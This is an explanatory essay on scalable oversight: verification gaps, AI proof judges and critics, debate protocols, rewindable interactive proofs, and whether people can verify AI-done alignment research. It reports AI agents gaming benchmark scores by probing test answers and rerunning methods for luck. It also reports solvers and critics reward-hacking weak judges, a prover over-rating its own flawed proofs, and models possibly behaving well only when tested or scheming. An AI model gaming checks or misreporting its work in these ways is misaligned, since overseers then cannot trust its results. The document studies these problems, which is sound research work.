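Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right. It then discards the 50 answers it trusts least, and 30 of the remaining 50 are right. Accuracy has risen from 40 to 60 percent, so the gap is 20 points. If the model had discarded answers at random, the gap would have been about zero.

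Song and colleagues measured this gap in models that are now old. On four-by-four sudoku puzzles, the largest Qwen-2 model solved 9 percent, and filtering raised this to 26 percent. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing, although checking a grid that small takes only a few comparisons. On trivia questions, no Qwen-2 model gained a full point. The researchers had expected this, because a model that doesn't know a fact has little to check an answer against. When they repeatedly trained models on their own filtered answers, the gap almost vanished within two or three rounds.

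*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) suggests that recognising a fact can be easier for a model than recalling it. The researchers taught eight models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to tell the right answer from a wrong one before they could produce it, and they lost this ability more slowly than the ability to produce the answer when trained on other material. This is compatible with the trivia result, because the researchers supplied the wrong answers, while the earlier models had to reject mistakes that they had found plausible enough to write. When the researchers replaced a fact with a new one, the models gave the new answer but often accepted both the old and new answers as correct.

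A model can also learn to check answers it can't produce. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes small models trained to recognise a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Some of them reliably told correct routes from incorrect ones but never wrote a correct route.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same term for almost the opposite quantity. Its gap is the share of questions for which a model produces at least one right answer, minus the share for which the verifier picks a right one. A large gap is therefore bad, because the verifier is missing right answers that the model produced. In the paper's experiments, a model answered each question 100 times. Its first answer was right 68.4 percent of the time, and at least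 one of the 100 was right for 91.9 percent of the questions. Picking the most common answer was right for 72.2 percent. The paper's system, Weaver, combined the scores of 33 other models, giving more weight to those it estimated to be more accurate, and reached 87.7 percent.

Weaver thus reduced the gap from about 20 points to 4, using verifiers that were individually unreliable. But three of the four tests were multiple choice, where a model that tries 100 times may pick the right option by luck. The result is therefore weaker evidence about tasks where wrong answers can take any form.

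### AI judges of mathematical proofs

Proofs in ordinary language are a harder test, because a verifier has to follow the whole argument. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that models trained only to reach correct final answers often accepted proofs with obvious logical flaws. They therefore trained a verifier on proofs that experts had scored 0, 0.5 or 1, and rewarded it for matching their scores.

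Under this reward, the verifier could earn full marks on a proof that deserved 0 by giving it 0 for an invented reason. The researchers added a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score. The quality of the verifier's reports, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's proof scores stayed equally accurate.

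They then used the verifier to train a model to write proofs. At first this model tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws, so they also rewarded it for rating them accurately. With a lot of computing time for checking and revising, the finished model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded those proofs, so the score doesn't depend on the verifier's grades.

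Competition problems are still a long way from unfamiliar advanced mathematics. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, asked models to judge 888 AI-written proofs that experts had examined in full. Four of the 11 models did as follows:

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
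| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |

The researchers chose proofs on which another model's repeated verdicts disagreed, so ordinary proofs are probably easier to judge. Newer models have also come out since. The gap between the last two columns matters for people who rely on an AI critic, because GPT-5.5 rejected nearly three-quarters of the invalid proofs but could not have shown a person the actual error in many of them.

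Across the 11 models, skill at proving correlated only weakly with overall skill at judging (0.21) but much more strongly with rejecting invalid proofs (0.78). GPT-5.5 was the best prover but rejected many valid proofs over trivial omissions. Kong and colleagues got better results by training a smaller model specifically to judge proofs and accepting a proof only if it passed all eight separate checks. On 94 proofs kept out of training, this method accepted 79 percent of the valid ones and rejected 85 percent of the invalid ones.

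Checking may still need less ability than solving. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) found that small open models were at most about 11 points less accurate than leading ones at judging olympiad proofs, although they are much worse at writing them. The small models typically failed by repeating the flawed reasoning and approving it, or by filling in a missing step without reporting that it was missing. One remedy was to ask the model to repair the proof, then reject the proof if the repair was substantial. Twelve such instructions together exposed almost all of 140 known errors, but many of them also led the models to reject correct proofs. The researchers ended up accepting a proof only if at least 8 of 12 checks accepted it.

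### Critics

A critic doesn't have to be right every time if the judge can check its objections. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries and of answers to simple artificial tasks. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues report in *FindTheFlaws* (2025) that people who read the critiques found about 50 percent more flaws in the summaries than people who didn't.

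Saunders and colleagues also wanted to know whether a critic tells people about all the flaws it can detect. They compared three figures:

- G (generator): the average quality of the model's answers.
- D (discriminator): the quality of the answer it picks from several when it simply rates them.
- C (critique): the quality of the answer that comes out best when the choice depends on how serious the flaws in its written critiques are.

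Suppose 50 percent of a model's summaries are good. Choosing among them by the model's ratings gives a good one 70 percent of the time, and choosing by its critiques does so 60 percent of the time. The 20-point gap between ratings and unselected summaries means that the model recognises good work better than it produces it. The 10-point gap between ratings and critiques suggests that it detects some flaws it doesn't point out. Saunders and colleagues found signs of this even in their large models. This is a problem because a bare rating from an untrusted model gives a human supervisor nothing to check.

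C was higher than D in some simple tasks, but this doesn't mean the models could explain more than they knew, because C also reflected the knowledge of the people who checked whether the critiques were valid.

Summaries are short, and an ordinary reader can confirm that one has left something out. To test critics on harder material, Recchia and colleagues assembled five sets of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. Experts confirmed that each solution was right or marked where it went wrong, so researchers can see whether a critic found the real error or rejected a wrong answer for a bad reason. On some sets, experts did better than the best models of early 2025.

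*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when a critic helps a weaker AI judge. One model solved a programming task or visual puzzle and argued for its solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. The paper compared this judge with one that heard only from the solver.

In three of five pairings of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic made almost no difference. Those critics were no better than their judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones. After receiving a critique, the judges also did much less checking of their own, and summarised the disagreement instead of testing it.

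Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the three successful ones also involved the most capable models. Still, the result gives developers two things to measure before they rely on a critic: whether it outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks its objections. Letting the solver and critic reply to each other did not help, so a single critique may be enough for tasks like these.

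### Assistants all the way up

The plan that Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, in which AI assistants help people evaluate complex work, is called recursive reward modelling. Suppose people want an AI to design a computer chip:

1. They divide the evaluation into easier questions, such as how fast the chip is, how hot it gets and whether it has security holes.
2. They train an assistant for each question, using human judgments of its answers.
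3. They judge whole chip designs with the assistants' help, and fit a reward model to those judgments.
4. They train the chip designer on that reward model. The trained designer can later serve as an assistant in evaluating something larger, such as a data centre.

Each assistant has a narrower job than the designer, and people can test some assistants against measurements. But errors can build up. If every level gets 5 percent of evaluations wrong and nobody corrects the mistakes, about 23 percent are wrong after five levels. Dividing the evaluation into questions can also leave something out. A chip might be fast, cool and secure but too expensive to make, and no assistant would report this unless somebody had thought to ask.

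Bowman and colleagues tested a simple kind of assistance in their sandwiching experiments, which use a model more able than lay people but less able than experts. Lay people chatted with the unreliable model while answering exam questions and questions about stories they could not read in full. They did better than both the model alone and unaided lay people, though they had no special training in how to question the model.

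Such an experiment can show that a method gets people closer to expert judgment, but not that the method will still work when the AI is better than the experts or is trying to deceive the people it helps. Bowman and colleagues' model made unintentional mistakes, whereas a deceptive model would choose the mistakes its users were least likely to catch.

### One claim through a debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two AIs to argue against each other in front of a human judge, who would decide the winner. A debate can reduce a huge disagreement to a small one. For example, debater A claims that the 1,048,576 payments in a company's records add up to $80 million, and debater B says that this is wrong. The judge has no time to add them up, so the debate goes like this:

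1. A gives a total for each half of the payments. The two must add up to $80 million.
2. B picks the half whose total is wrong.
3. A divides that half in two and gives a total for each part, and B picks again.
4. After 20 divisions, one payment is left. The judge looks it up and compares it with the amount A gave.

If the original total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too. B can keep picking a wrong half until only a single false payment is left, and A loses. If the total is right and A answers honestly, every part that B picks is also right, and A wins. The judge does 20 small additions and looks up one payment instead of a million.

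In principle, a judge with limited time can get the right answer to any problem in the class PSPACE from two perfect debaters. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the input, even if the computation takes exponentially long. If only debater A speaks, once, the judge can check the certificates that define NP. If debater B can reply, the judge can also settle claims such as "this program has no bug", since B can name a bug if there is one. With more turns, the question becomes whether A has a move such that, whatever B replies, A has another move, and so on until A wins. Deciding who wins such a game, with polynomially many turns, is as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

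This guarantee needs one debater to argue for the truth, as *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) stresses. Suppose A in the example has falsified a single payment, and B is working with A or picks halves at random. B will then almost certainly lead the judge to a correct payment, and the false total will stand. Supporters of debate hope that competition will make telling the truth the best way to win, even for an AI that isn't honest by nature. But that requires debaters who are good enough to find the winning arguments and don't cooperate with each other, and a judge they can't easily fool.

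A debater may also be able to find the right answer but not explain it. Recchia and colleagues give the example of an AI that predicts the next word of a document. Its best guess may rest on thousands of statistical patterns that it can't describe, while a different word is easy to defend. Training it to win debates could teach it to give the word it can defend instead of its best guess.

### Obfuscated arguments

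In the payments example, B can always find the false half by adding it up. In many arguments, B has no such way to find the error. Suppose A presents an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. B may have good reason to think the conclusion is wrong, but can only pick a step at random. The judge will then find nothing wrong with that step 999 times in 1,000.

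Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. The judge can't side with B whenever B claims there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest B could say the same about a sound argument. Siding with A unless B finds the flaw would reward A for making arguments that nobody can check. The PSPACE theorem doesn't help here, because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could find the false step.

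In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen and others proposed a version called prover-estimator debate, in which B gives a probability for each step and doesn't have to name the false one. Its guarantee covers only arguments whose conclusions don't depend on very small differences in those probabilities. It's hard to say whether the most important arguments will usually meet this condition, and experiments with short debates can't settle the question.

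### Do debates help real judges?

Early experiments compared debate with "consultancy", in which one AI argues for an answer that may be wrong and the judge can question the AI. Debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't read. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many errors in consultancies with human judges arose because the consultant hid the relevant evidence. An opposing debater would have had a reason to bring it up. When the judge could see all the material, the results were much more mixed.

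Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. By design, about half of the participants had a mistaken belief about the general topic. Each participant first chose between a true statement and a false one. In the main debate condition, they then read an argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three short turns each, and chose again. Accuracy in this condition rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. In a separate group that had a single consultant instead of a debate, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

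The debates corrected some mistaken beliefs, but 57.6 percent is not much better than chance. The percentages correspond to a group of 92 people, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 47 to 68 percent. The debate group also started lower than the consultancy group and so had more room to improve.

In a larger pool of people who had read debates, 61 percent of all final answers were right, compared with 74 percent of those given with at least 75 percent confidence. A vote that combined several people's answers, weighted by confidence, was right 65 percent of the time. Letting them discuss the debate first brought no further gain.

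AI judges benefited less consistently. When the researchers gave them no starting belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent but lowered the small model Gemma-3-4B's from 72 to 48 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, though this could have been chance. Debate may hurt weak judges because they take in the arguments without checking them, as Elasky and colleagues' results suggest, but Carro and colleagues didn't test this directly.

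### Training with a debate

Judging a few finished debates is easier than providing the reward for a long training run, because during training an AI can learn to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested debate as a source of training reward at Google DeepMind. One model played both a solver of mathematics problems and a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

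Without a critic, the solver soon learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without the critic and 77.3 percent when the researchers trained directly on correct answers. The gain in peak accuracy is small, but it matters more that accuracy didn't then collapse, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

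The critic could cheat too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this but left less room to explain a complicated flaw. Developers could spot this extreme case without an answer key, since no solver should lose almost every time. A critic that won 10 percent too often would be much harder to notice. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to mislead the judge.

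When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, letting the solver reply to the critic offset the loss. Replies had made no difference in Elasky and colleagues' tests, but those models weren't being trained to win. Replies may help only once the critic has learned to make misleading objections.

### Answers that are easy to follow

Prover-verifier training tries to make the solver's own explanation easier to check. Recchia and colleagues describe a version by Jan Hendrik Kirchner and others from 2024, which used school mathematics:

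1. A "helpful" prover earns rewards for correct solutions that a smaller model, the verifier, accepts.
2. A "sneaky" prover earns rewards for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. The verifier trains on both kinds of solution and learns to tell them apart.
4. The provers train against the improved verifier, and the process repeats.

The sneaky prover is used to find the verifier's weaknesses so that further training can correct them. By contrast, in the experiment by Wen and colleagues described earlier, training for approval made wrong answers more convincing, and the judges received no training in resisting them. Kirchner and colleagues found that their method made solutions easier to check than training for correctness alone did, though the model solved somewhat fewer problems.

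People may reasonably accept a slightly less capable model whose mistakes they can see. But the method needs a source of correct answers to train the verifier. For tasks that nobody can grade, developers would have to train on easier ones and hope that the model's explanations stay clear on the harder ones.

### Questioning a prover that can't remember

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (October 2026) propose a method that doesn't assume any AI is honest. People control the computer an AI runs on, so they can save its state, ask a question, and then restore the saved state so that the AI won't remember the question. The researchers call this a rewindable interactive proof.

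The method is for computations that use many answers from an "oracle", a source that the verifier can consult but not analyse. The oracle could be a database, or a human expert who decides whether a document is relevant. Consulting the expert a million times would be too expensive. Leaving out the coding theory, the verification works as follows:

1. The prover runs the whole computation and fixes a record of the oracle's answers and every later step.
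2. The verifier saves the prover's state.
3. The verifier asks about one place in the record, restores the saved state, and asks about another. A special encoding spreads any false step across much of the record, so a few places are enough to check that the output follows from the recorded answers.
4. The verifier picks some of the recorded answers at random and puts the same questions to the real oracle.

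Rewinding prevents a dishonest prover from adjusting each reply to fit its earlier ones. Each reply must instead fit a record that the prover fixed before the verifier asked any questions. This fails if the prover can store notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't rewind.

Step 4 checks only a sample, so the method requires a robust computation, meaning one whose output can't be changed by a small share of wrong oracle answers. Suppose an expert would judge 60 percent of a million documents relevant, and the output is whether most of them are. To reverse the output, a prover would have to falsify about 100,000 answers, or 10 percent. A random check of 44 answers would then catch at least one false answer 99 percent of the time, and the same sample size would work for a billion documents. But if the margin were a single document, one false answer could reverse the output, and the sample would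 almost certainly miss it.

In an experiment with pictures of handwritten digits, the oracle was a program that guessed a digit from six visible pixels. The computation queried it on many random sets of six pixels and took a majority vote. For the largest version, direct evaluation took 67 million oracle queries, while the verifier made a median of about 76, with at most about a one in a trillion chance of accepting a wrong result. The verifier took about an eighth as long as direct evaluation, not counting a one-time preparation for each computation, and the prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation.

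These votes must have been lopsided, because 76 random checks give that much certainty only if a prover would have to falsify roughly 30 percent of the answers to change the result. Closer votes would take proportionally more checks.

### Which real tasks are robust enough?

The condition fits questions about large collections, where no single item decides the answer. Examples are whether most customer complaints concern the same fault, or whether a set of medical records mostly follows a treatment guideline. Estimates of an average could also qualify if they are given as a broad range, such as "between 5 and 10 percent", and the true figure is well inside it.

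Guan and colleagues suggest using the method to train an AI that reads hundreds of pages of company records and decides which laws the company has broken. This could work if evidence of a violation appears throughout the records. It wouldn't work if the answer depended on one email, because a prover could give a false answer about that email alone. For the same reason, the method can't be used to search for security holes, where one hole is enough to make a system insecure, or to check an ordinary mathematical proof, where one false step can invalidate the whole argument.

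The method also requires an exact procedure for getting from the oracle's answers to the output. This is easy to write for a majority vote, but nobody has such a procedure for deciding whether a research plan is wise. The theory also assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, while experts disagree with each other and sometimes contradict themselves. If an expert is wrong about a third of the documents, the method can at best confirm what that expert would have concluded after reading them all.

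## Can people verify alignment research done by AI?

People can verify the parts of alignment research that produce a measurable result, and AI agents already do some of that work well. But nobody has shown that people can reliably verify the judgment this research is supposed to support, which is whether a more capable AI system is safe to use. A mistake in that judgment could be much worse than a mistake in most other research, because it could lead developers to deploy a dangerous system.

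### Why developers want AI to do this research

In 2023 OpenAI set up a team to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within four years. AXRP's *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview with one of the team's leaders, describes the plan to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher about as good as a human one and then use it to solve the rest of the problem. Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do*, calls automating safety research the main plan of many AI companies.

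The main reason to have AI do alignment research is speed. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, worries that AI will greatly speed up the development of more capable AI while safety work still depends on a small number of slow humans. Carlsmith also thinks that an AI that does research as well as top human experts would be easier to make safe than a superintelligence, and could then help make a superintelligence safe.

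### Leike's argument

Leike made the case for this plan in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. In his view, people only need an AI that helps them make progress on alignment faster, rather than a way to solve it once and for all. They can then spend their own time judging the AI's work, which Leike thinks is much easier than producing it. The AI doesn't have to be fully aligned, because people would throw away anything they couldn't rigorously evaluate.

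Leike adds that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, this would be a problem for human research too. Someone who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else that the solution worked, so every developer would have to solve it independently.

This is a good reply to the claim that humans can solve alignment but could never recognise a solution from an AI, but it doesn't show that people can judge AI's work as well as they judge each other's. Carlsmith points out that when people evaluate a colleague's research, they usually also have evidence that the colleague is trying to do it well. A manager whose code review catches only honest mistakes can still trust the result if the programmer isn't hiding anything. People may not have that evidence about an AI trained to win approval. Researchers can also convince one another and still be wrong.

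In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike was more optimistic, but his argument had partly changed. Anthropic had made little progress on hard "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria, despite working on them for much of 2025. Leike thought automated research might not need that progress, because researchers had found ways to measure success in several areas of alignment. In automated auditing, for example, one AI tries to make another misbehave and a third grades the conversation. Where no such measure exists, people could write a rubric and keep improving it. Agents with poor research taste could try many ideas and repeat the most interesting experiments.

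Leike also expects people to understand a human-level AI researcher's work, since alignment is their own field, and would leave aligning superintelligence to that researcher. People would then have less to verify, but the decision to hand over the work would be very important. If they trust the wrong researcher, they may not understand its later work well enough to notice their mistake.

### Wentworth's ignorant client

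*Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) compares people who would hand alignment research to AI to the client in a comedy sketch. The client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink, and the expert can't get the client to understand why this is impossible. Wentworth expects people to be just as ignorant when they ask AI to align systems much smarter than humans. They won't know what to ask for or be able to tell an expert from a confident fraud. They also won't notice when the work is wrong, so they can't correct it by trial and error.

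A reviewer replies below the essay that people find it easier to understand an idea than to invent it, so a client can still benefit from an expert. The reviewer also makes much the same point as Leike about persuading others, and accepts that this only helps cautious clients. A reckless company might ask its AI for a plan and carry out the reckless one it gets back.

Leike seems to have in mind a client who is an alignment researcher reading work at roughly their own level, while Wentworth seems to mean one who wants to align a system that nobody has built yet, so no human expert has experience with the problem. Wentworth advises people to learn more about the hard parts of alignment themselves, because even a partial understanding makes them better clients. This advice seems sensible whether Leike or Wentworth is right.

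### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

How well people can judge alignment research also depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith distinguishes three:

- "Number go up" research tries to improve a precise score, such as how often a model resists agreeing with a user's mistake. Once people have chosen the score, a computer can rank the results.
- "Normal science" includes most experimental work. Reviewers ask whether an experiment was well run, whether an explanation fits the data and what else it predicts. These questions are less exact, but new experiments and mathematics help to settle them, and scientists have a good record of reaching agreement.
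- "Conceptual research" has neither experiments nor formal proofs that could settle the matter in time. People can only think and argue about it, as they do in philosophy, and they often go on disagreeing. In alignment it includes theories of what an agent is and overall arguments that a system is safe.

Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it, not by how much imagination it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could check it against mathematics and observation.

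Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating experimental alignment research. Researchers can run experiments on a model at computer speed and look inside it, which gives them much better access than neuroscientists have to a brain. AI could then do a lot of this research to find better ways of judging conceptual work. For instance, researchers could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people find them. They could also test an AI's forecasts on events after its training data ended.

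Such tests need cases where people already agree on the answer or the mistake. A method that passes them might still fail on the questions that make conceptual research hard to judge, where experts can't agree on what would count as a mistake. Carlsmith acknowledges that the experiments are harder to run in the fields that most resemble conceptual alignment research.

### Nine Claude agents and one score

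Anthropic has tested AI agents on alignment problems of the first kind. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem that resembles the supervision of AI by less capable people. A weak model labels training examples, sometimes wrongly, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The agents had to find training methods that would let the strong model do much better than its teacher. The score was the "performance gap recovered":

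gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The best accuracy is the strong model's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. For example, if the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the best accuracy is 80 percent, a strong model that is right 70 percent of the time has recovered half the gap between the two.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap. The agents proposed their own methods, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. They recovered 97 percent of the gap after five days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

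The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because they worked many more hours and could submit an unlimited number of attempts. Each submission returned a score on the test questions, so the agents could keep whatever happened to score well. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect made the test set part of the search.

The researchers therefore tried the two leading methods on new tasks, allowing changes only to their settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94 percent of the gap in mathematics and 47 percent in coding, which was still twice the human result. The second-best recovered 75 percent in mathematics but made coding worse. The researchers also adapted one of the top ideas, which had recovered 78 percent in the original experiment, to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. It improved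 the result by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect that their way of reading the model's preferences was too simple, so this trial doesn't rule the idea out.

### How the agents gamed the score

Some agents found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, and told the strong model to choose it without consulting the teacher. In coding, agents ran the programs that the model was supposed to judge. Others tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. An agent could also find the correct answer to a test question by changing only that answer, submitting again and checking whether the score went up.

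None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the environment. Testing on a different set of questions didn't always expose the tricks, because some of them worked there too. But the researchers did detect and disqualify the entries that used them, and they report spending far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent those methods themselves.

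This supports Leike's claim that judging alignment research can be easier than doing it. But much of the judging came from the score, and the methods used ideas that the researchers knew. Wen and colleagues expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce methods that people find hard to verify, and they suggest training the agents to make their work easier to follow.

### Ten alignment failures

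In the second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried harder to keep the agents away from the test. They had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. These included deception, power seeking and agreeing with users' mistakes. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, and each method had about 30 minutes of training time on one processor.

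The checks worked as follows:

1. The agents tried to improve scores on three to five public benchmarks without seeing the test questions. A method got no credit overall if it failed to improve any one of the benchmarks.
2. A separate program rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.
3. The researchers tested the leading methods on another benchmark that the agents had never seen or heard of.
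4. They then used automated audits, in which an AI invented new situations and tried to provoke the same misbehaviour over several turns of conversation.
5. They repeated the tests on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

In all ten cases, the top-ranked method outperformed the untrained model on the unseen benchmark. The methods also did better in almost all the audits, and the improvements carried over to the larger models. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the results didn't generalise, so the variety of tests seems to have mattered.

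Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also proposed methods for seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was chosen from about 150 attempts.

The check on general abilities was also fairly weak, because it could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. It could rule out a severe loss, but not a smaller one that would still be noticeable. The winning methods lowered the models' scores for following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

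A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had rerun the same method hoping to get a better score by luck, and none of the cheating attempts became a winning method. The monitor was the same model as the agents, though, and might miss tricks that would also fool a human reader. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

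The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the best result scored 65 percent in an audit covering all ten problems, compared with 72 percent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. This test is closer to what developers expect to face, where an AI helps to align its successor. However, it is weaker evidence than the main experiment because the agent was trying to improve the score on the same audit that was used to measure its success.

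The two studies show that agents can do useful alignment research when people supply good measurements. They provide much less evidence about work without such measurements, and Chen and colleagues explicitly limit their conclusions accordingly.

### The AI Security Institute's argument

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argued in May 2026 that the lack of good measurements could make automated alignment research fail even if no AI tries to sabotage it. They consider a plan in which AI agents help to estimate the probability that the next generation of agents isn't scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). If the risk looks low enough, developers deploy the new agents, which then help to assess the generation after them.

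As with recursive reward modelling, a mistake early in this chain can affect everything after it. Bowkis and colleagues expect serious mistakes for four main reasons.

### Researchers can measure alignment only by proxies

Developers can't safely test whether a powerful AI would do serious harm by giving it the chance. They have to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and readings of a model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge how well these results predict the AI's behaviour when the stakes are real. Bowkis and colleagues think human judgment is systematically flawed on this task.

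The proxies have some value. In the August study, methods that did better on the benchmarks also tended to do better in audits that the agents hadn't optimised for. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reports that audits, fixed tests and users' impressions all suggest that models became better behaved during 2025. It would be surprising for such different measures to agree if none of them tracked anything real.

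They could still share an important gap, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during it, and a model that would seize power if it could may never get the opportunity in a test. Leike reports early signs that models notice when they are being tested, but thinks this explains little of the improvement, at least for Anthropic's models. The premise therefore seems right about the rare, catastrophic behaviour that worries the Institute most, but weaker for everyday misbehaviour that developers can observe directly.

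### The evidence is correlated

Suppose ten studies each suggest that a new agent is safe. Before the studies, safety and scheming seemed equally likely, and each result is twice as likely if the agent is safe as if it is scheming. If the studies are independent, safety is now 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely as scheming, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1 percent.

Now suppose that all ten studies rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and that this theory has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, a scheming agent passes the studies as easily as a safe one. Given that chance, the probability that an agent that passes all ten is scheming is about 9 percent, more than 90 times as high as before. Ten more studies that rely on the same theory would barely reduce it. People who overlook the shared theory would underestimate this probability, even if no individual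 study contains a mistake.

Human scientists share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to make the problem worse, because many agents have the same weights and training. Anthropic's studies offer some support for this. In the April study, agents that didn't get different starting points soon settled on similar ideas. Different starting points helped, but they wouldn't remove assumptions that all the agents learned in training. In the August study, 98 percent of the methods for reducing agreement with users' mistakes used essentially the same form of training.

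Developers can map some of these connections. Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that record how the probability of one claim depends on others. In the example, such a diagram would show that all ten studies depend on one theory, and the final estimate could account for that. The diagram can't include a shared assumption that nobody has noticed.

### The surviving errors are the ones reviewers miss

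Agents trained on human approval learn to avoid the mistakes that people notice. Suppose an agent makes 50 coding errors and 50 bad assumptions, and reviewers notice 90 percent of the coding errors but only 10 percent of the bad assumptions. If training removes those same percentages, the agent will then make 5 coding errors and 45 bad assumptions.

The total number of mistakes has halved, but reviewers now find only about 9 instead of 50, so the agent looks more than 80 percent better. The number they miss has fallen only from 50 to 41. Reviewers who judge the agent by the mistakes they find will trust it much more than they should.

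In this example, training doesn't increase the number of hidden mistakes. It would do so only if it also made mistakes more convincing or created new ones. This happened in the earlier experiments on training for human approval, but the judges in those experiments had only minutes for each answer, whereas a team deciding whether to deploy a powerful AI could take months.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI to make mistakes that wouldn't occur to a human. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. That mistake is easy to spot, but models can also pick up much subtler clues about who wrote a text. The unexpected tricks in the April experiment make this concern more plausible, although people caught the ones that Wen and colleagues report.

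### Tasks that are unsafe to verify

Science often recovers from bad judgment because later experiments expose it. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on this kind of correction. If they wrongly conclude that a powerful AI is safe, they may find out only after it has done irreparable harm.

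*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a researcher on the Institute's alignment team, describes such tasks as "unsafe to verify". People could find the answer by trying the system, but the trial might be catastrophic. The note compares this with testing a drug. Tests on cells in a dish are safe but may not show how the drug affects a person, and the direct test of giving it to a patient may kill them.

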